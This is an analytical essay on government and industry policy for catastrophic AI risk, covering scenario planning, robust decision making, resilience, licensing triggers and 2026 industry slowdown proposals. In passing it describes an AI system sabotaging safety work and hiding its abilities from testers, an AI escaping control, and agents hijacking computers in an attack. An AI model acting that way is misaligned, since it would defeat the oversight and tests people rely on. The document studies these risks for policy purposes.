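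In June, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible because helping a capable group with a known weapon is easier than enabling it to create a new one. But under a strict rule-out approach, a company would have to ask whether its tests excluded the more dangerous ability, even if the evidence suggested that the model lacked it. Anthropic's approach reserves the higher category for models that probably belong there, but it also relies more on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model.

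### What the rule costs

No test can exclude a capability completely, so developers who say they "cannot rule out" a danger have to decide how likely it must be to justify safeguards. If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss from a dangerous model, they are worth adding once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 percent. If they cost $10 million, the chance has to exceed 20 percent. A developer that acts on any remaining doubt would add the safeguards in both cases, however small the chance.

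A developer that restricts every model its tests fail to clear will restrict many harmless models once the tests no longer separate them from dangerous ones. If five of 100 models are dangerous, a good test might fail to clear those five and five harmless ones, so the developer would restrict ten models, half of them rightly. As models improve, most of them score near the top of the test. If it then fails to clear 75 harmless models as well as the five dangerous ones, the developer restricts 80. It still restricts every dangerous model, but only one in 16 of the restricted models is dangerous.

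Users bear much of the burden when developers restrict a model to guard against a worst case. A virologist may lose help with ordinary research, and a security team may be unable to use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. Better tests would reduce this burden, but a realistic trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

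A cautious developer may also lose customers to less careful rivals. Mengesha and colleagues note that, since its February 2026 revision, Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown depend on competitors taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The condition makes commercial sense, but if every company adopted it, each could end up waiting for the others to act.

### The hardest scenarios first

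On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes the five scenarios for 2030 that participants considered. The scenarios combine three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier.

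| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Near the present level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Gradual disempowerment | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
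| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Existential catastrophe | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to start immediately with the most challenging scenarios. They argue that these scenarios are becoming more plausible, could arrive soon and would do enormous damage. They therefore consider likelihood and timing as well as severity, which pure worst-case reasoning would not. They also recommend that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

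Another reason to start with the hardest scenarios is that preparing for them can take a long time. A government can improve a hospital's cyber defences in a year or two, while a treaty between rival powers may take much longer. Officials who wait for clear evidence of superintelligence could have no time left to negotiate one.

The hardest scenarios can call for conflicting measures. Governments might try to prevent a rogue superintelligence by allowing only one closely supervised project, but that could make Hyperpower more likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise this danger and recommend checks on power within companies, within countries and between them. Ranking scenarios by severity doesn't settle which measure should take priority. The organisers also chose scenarios that would reveal neglected dangers, so the ranking isn't a forecast.

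### Seven existential scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They wanted to avoid a set of scenarios that merely reflected current fears. In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios used in US national emergency planning were about terrorism, which distorted the list of abilities officials thought they needed.

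In each class, they picked three dimensions with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the dimensions were whether access to AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The four classes have 32 combinations in all. The paper says the finished set has 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

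The researchers then graded severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential. The seven existential scenarios form the worst-case subset. That number depends partly on the method, because the researchers chose the most severe scenario when several fitted the same combination. They also had not yet graded the cyber scenarios, so the subset could grow.

The researchers listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do in a crisis and have rated 13 of them so far. They found that nine would be needed in global catastrophes and the other four only in existential scenarios. All four are ways of containing AI by cutting off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If a larger study confirms this result, preparing for existential scenarios would require only a few more powers, though a government could do serious damage by misusing some of them.

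For each scenario, they counted the capabilities a government could not do without. The counts varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes, which is a stronger challenge to current practice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, so lacking even one of those could ruin the response.

Scenarios in the same class might need different responses. Officials could stop a misbehaving system in a single data centre by cutting its power, but they would need help from many companies and countries to stop copies spread across rented servers. An official who chose one of these as the reasonable worst case for loss of control could prepare well for it and badly for the other.

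The classes did differ in how much a government could improvise. The paper's measure of the shortfall was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could handle more of the work. All these results are tentative because members of the research team did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

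### A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center ran a pre-mortem on an AI-assisted terrorist attack, meaning they assumed the attack had already happened and worked out why. They counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist on the team, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they chose these thresholds because some frontier AI laws use them. This worst case is much smaller than OpenAI's "severe harm" or the extinction that CIGI's hardest scenario could bring.

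The researchers expect such an attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it and can limit what the model learns, train it to refuse, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper considers the best combinations of these protections very good against sustained misuse, though not perfect.

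Developers of open models have far fewer reliable protections, because users can change a model after downloading it. Casper says about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are available on Hugging Face alone. He also says open models usually trail closed ones by about six months, and he expected an open model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

Casper thinks a major attack will eventually happen and that the risk will become credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. The word "eventually" makes the prediction hard to test, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A 5 percent chance each year comes to about 40 percent over ten years. But he also says the aim of risk management is to make such attacks rarer and easier to endure, which doesn't require a precise forecast. Cutting the yearly chance from 5 to 2 percent would lower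 the ten-year figure to about 18 percent.

Like RAND's crisis games, the exercise is better at exposing weak defences than at showing how likely an attack is. The researchers also wanted a more informed discussion after any attack, when legislators would be under pressure to act quickly and could easily write rules for the wrong kind of model.

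## Which policies hold up across the range?

Legislators who wait for an attack before they think about rules will have little time to find out where those rules fail. They could do much of this work beforehand by testing a proposed law against many possible futures. A robust policy does acceptably well in most of them, though it may not be the best in any. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out a way to find such policies, now called robust decision making. They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

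### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best plan for it. If people distrust the prediction, they argue about that and never get to the plan. Robust decision making starts with the plan:

1. The people responsible for the decision agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
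3. They look for the conditions that distinguish the futures in which the plan fails.
4. The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions, consider whether the revision is worth its cost, and repeat the process.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. In 2005 the agency planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, counting it as a failure if its total cost was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change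 on imported water than the agency expected.

The agency could prepare for this combination without first agreeing on how likely it was. RAND kept the same plan but had the simulated agency compare supply and demand every five years and correct any large gap. The number of failures fell to about 30, and then to 25 with more recycling and more storage of surplus water.

These counts aren't probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody has said how likely each future is. The revised plan may also look better in the model than it would in practice, since the simulated agency always makes its corrections on time.

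A RAND study of terrorism insurance shows how much a single assumption can matter. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation. People who compare an AI law with doing nothing can make the same mistake. A legislature without a law on dangerous models is unlikely to do nothing after a disaster, so the realistic alternative to passing a careful rule now may be passing one in a hurry after a disaster.

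Lempert (2025) still recommends the method for climate policy in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a model of AI and society as good as the models of rivers and reservoirs. An analyst would have to do much of the analysis in words.

### A licence in three British scenarios

Suppose a government proposes to require a license for all training above a fixed amount of computing power, and to let developers release a model only after it passes safety tests. The government wants to prevent serious harm while keeping AI available at a reasonable price to firms that use it safely. An analyst could test the proposal in three of the British government's 2026 scenarios.

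In Slow Burn, firms are already reluctant to use AI and defences mostly keep up with misuse, so the licence prevents little harm and makes AI more expensive. In Open Frontier, criminals adapt models that anyone can download. Licensed firms obey the rule, but attackers use models from abroad or models trained with less computing power than the threshold. In Take-Off, there is a great deal of harm to prevent, but the leading system sabotages safety work inside the company before the system is released, and each fix appears to work. Officials who fear losing a race with China also have a reason to grant the licence anyway.

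The rule therefore works best if AI is very capable, few developers can build it, and tests reveal the danger in time. None of the three scenarios meets all these conditions.

The government could revise the rule so that developers must register large training runs now, but need a licence only once some model has shown a specified dangerous capability. The licence would then cover models that a company uses internally. The government would also pay for better computer security in hospitals and power companies. In Slow Burn, the licence never takes effect and developers only have to register large training runs. In Open Frontier, the better security helps no matter who trained the attacker's model. In Take-Off, a regulator could act on the leaked memo before the company released anything.

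The revised rule still fails in Take-Off if the system hides its abilities from testers. Another revision might protect employees who report dangers and place outside evaluators in the company. But no revision can guarantee that a government in a race will use its power to stop.

Whether a policy is robust also depends on which probabilities the analyst considers credible. In the earlier three-future decision table, building resilience has an expected value within 2 points of the best option whenever the chance of losing control is below about 14.6 percent. Restriction is within 2 points of the best option only when that chance is above about 5.6 percent. Someone who considers anything from zero to 14 percent credible would therefore choose resilience, while someone whose range runs from 6 to 50 percent would choose restriction.

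### The costs of preparing too little and too much

People who want governments to prepare for AI soon often argue that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues explain the reasoning. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators struggled to respond. If it arrived only in 2050, governments that had started preparing in the 2020s would have hired experts and built testing facilities early, but could have used them in the meantime.

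Sarma and colleagues also give the case against relying on this asymmetry. Money that governments spend on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and even block defensive uses of AI. Legislators easily overlook these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

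The argument also sets no clear limit on spending. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a project that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth $100 million. Nobody can measure such a small reduction, so almost any agency could claim that its own project achieves it. A thousand of these projects would cost $100 billion.

Sarma and colleagues would start with investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives or what kind it is. For governments, these include technical experts, the ability to evaluate models, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Officials who choose such a policy should state the timeline they are assuming and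 plan to revisit it.

They also think different kinds of policy should respond to different evidence:

| Policy area | When governments should act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | These programmes take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
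| Jobs and benefits | When job losses, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust |

The advice on jobs works only if disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance before workers need them. They also concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if human-level AI arrived between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders predict. So even their robust investments would help less if AI advanced that quickly, even though governments would need them most in that case.

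### Four groups of resilience measures

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures by whether each would still help if their own view of AI is wrong.

| Group | Examples | Useful in any future? |
|---|---|---|
| General strength of society | Protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Foundations for defence and policy | Research on risks, transparency rules, government expertise, international cooperation | Yes |
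| Direct defences | Early warning, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, wider use of AI by defenders | Yes |
| Wider distribution of AI and authority | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | No, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

The direct defences do well in the three British scenarios. Incident reporting would cost little in Slow Burn and would warn other victims in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, where each incident looks isolated, it might help somebody notice the pattern.

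Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously distribute AI and authority more widely for now, and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected. To change course, a government could merge two regulators fairly easily, but it could not recall an open model from everyone who had downloaded it. It could only try to prevent later releases. Officials who take superintelligence seriously therefore have good reason to be more careful about open releases than about other ways of promoting competition.

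### Can governments limit who has powerful AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation would work for long. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and falling costs allow more groups to train capable models. Criminals can ignore a licence. Governments would have to monitor more and more people to keep the restrictions effective.

They also expect restrictions to create new weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and an attacker could similarly exploit a flaw in one AI model across every product that relies on it. If only a few companies can build frontier models, only their researchers have the access needed to study them closely.

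Some researchers would rather strengthen the targets of cyberattacks. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained an advantage because they had fuller access to their own systems. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker learned the method from AI, a website or a textbook.

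People who expect a superintelligence have good reasons to disagree. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, a government can watch all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might look necessary in that case. Resilience also assumes that people can still repair the damage, which they could not do after permanently losing control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can achieve a delay of a few months at most, but even that can be valuable. A software company could easily fix a flaw it had just learned about in that time, though not every hospital could replace its old computers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same benefit in voluntary evaluations before release, which they think could help defenders prepare.

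### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. They argue that a measure needs a stronger justification the more it anticipates harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. It is also harder to justify if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same danger.

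Critics of restricting AI models object mainly to the burden of enforcement and the risk of escalation. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspections, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though the enriched uranium needed for a bomb is hard to obtain. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. A government that restricts the best models would find open models nearly as capable, so it might restrict those next, and then limit where AI researchers can move. The critics ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

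Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed guaranteed access to private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The parallel is only partial because encryption mostly protects its users and cannot break into a company on its own. They also mention that the country accepted more government power when terrorist attacks with dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance.

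They admit that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies all to act, and the US federal government is poor at organising that kind of work. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. This weakens their case, because a good resilience programme may be no more likely than a good licensing law. A fair comparison would use the version of each policy that a government would probably carry out.

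Their essay appeared about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. By their criteria, rules on how developers test a model's hacking skills now look much less extraordinary, because the harm has happened and the developer was responsible for it. The attack lends less support to restricting developers whose models have harmed nobody.

### Building capacity before the danger is proven

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments build the ability to regulate AI well but avoid heavy regulation for now. Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility that within ten years AI will cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Governments need years to hire experts, set up secure ways to receive company information and write flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock expect that governments that wait until the danger is obvious will have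 missed the best time for a proportionate response.

They propose many of the same policies as Narayanan and Kapoor, including transparency rules, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They also propose reports to a federal agency, independent audits, government tests of frontier models and better protection against theft. These would burden developers very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

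Protecting AI models against theft limits who can obtain them, and it doesn't require a licensing system. If a company finds that an unreleased model is dangerous, it can delay the release, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the model.

Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its advanced R1 system. An agency could have changed the threshold faster than a legislature. But flexible definitions, like the Ban Superintelligence Act, would also give officials more power.

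They are less convincing on money. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital, and they would accept a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted. This is the open-ended argument that Sarma and colleagues warn about. Governments are also short of AI experts, whom companies can pay many times a government salary. Even if the pay improved, slow hiring would still put some of them off.

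Critics might also fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or against political opponents. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because of this concern, but they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as a loss of control, would require quick and decisive executive action. Under their plan, a government could find out that an AI system was escaping and still lack the legal power to cut off its computers.

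### Triggers and the time they leave

Winter and Bullock suggest if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. The revised licence is one example. Whoever drafts it would have to choose an indicator, who measures it, the level that triggers the rule, and what the government must then do.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that make officials reconsider their plans, but warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. These are good reasons to avoid drastic automatic measures. But officials can easily satisfy a duty to reconsider by holding a meeting and leaving their plans unchanged.

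A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. The Californian water agency could check its indicator every five years, but an indicator that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in that time. Suppose that AI agents become seriously dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that a government needs a year to respond. It then has to act while the horizon is much shorter:

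| Doubling time | Doublings during the response | Horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 9 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so on the fastest trend the government should already have acted. On the slower trends, the trigger is above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, so officials might not notice when AI reaches it. They could choose a lower trigger, but would then have more false alarms. A government that needed only three months to respond could wait until the horizon reached about 79 hours even on the fastest trend, though it would need a better way to measure horizons that long. Being able to wait longer is a more precise argument for building capacity early than the claim that almost any spending is worthwhile.

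### The September 2026 proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow AI development at a time when no government had committed to doing so. He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His two main reasons were the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

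According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

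- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the step on evaluators is the only one Anthropic would take on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

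Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum. Zvi considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and thinks its example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. By late November, more than two of Amodei's six months had passed, and Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals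 for audits or shutdown powers.

A slowdown by the leading companies alone would probably gain less time than Amodei hopes. Suppose their rivals are six months behind and keep their usual pace while the leaders slow to half speed. The rivals would catch up after a year, and the leaders would have delayed their own progress by only six months. The delay could last longer if the rivals depend on copying the leaders. Amodei wants to make copying harder and to keep advanced chips from China, so his plan relies partly on the kind of nonproliferation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to fail. A slowdown would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, some patients would die during an extra year of waiting.

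A narrow trigger could have worked in the summer of 2026. Suppose the law had already required any developer whose agents attacked an outside system to notify a regulator within days and suspend similar tests until inspectors had checked its controls. The July attack would have triggered these requirements without a forecast or a new vote in Congress. A law that halted all frontier training after the same attack would have been much harder to sustain. It would have stopped companies that had nothing to do with the attack, and a president who opposed a slowdown could have asked Congress to repeal it or told officials not to enforce it.
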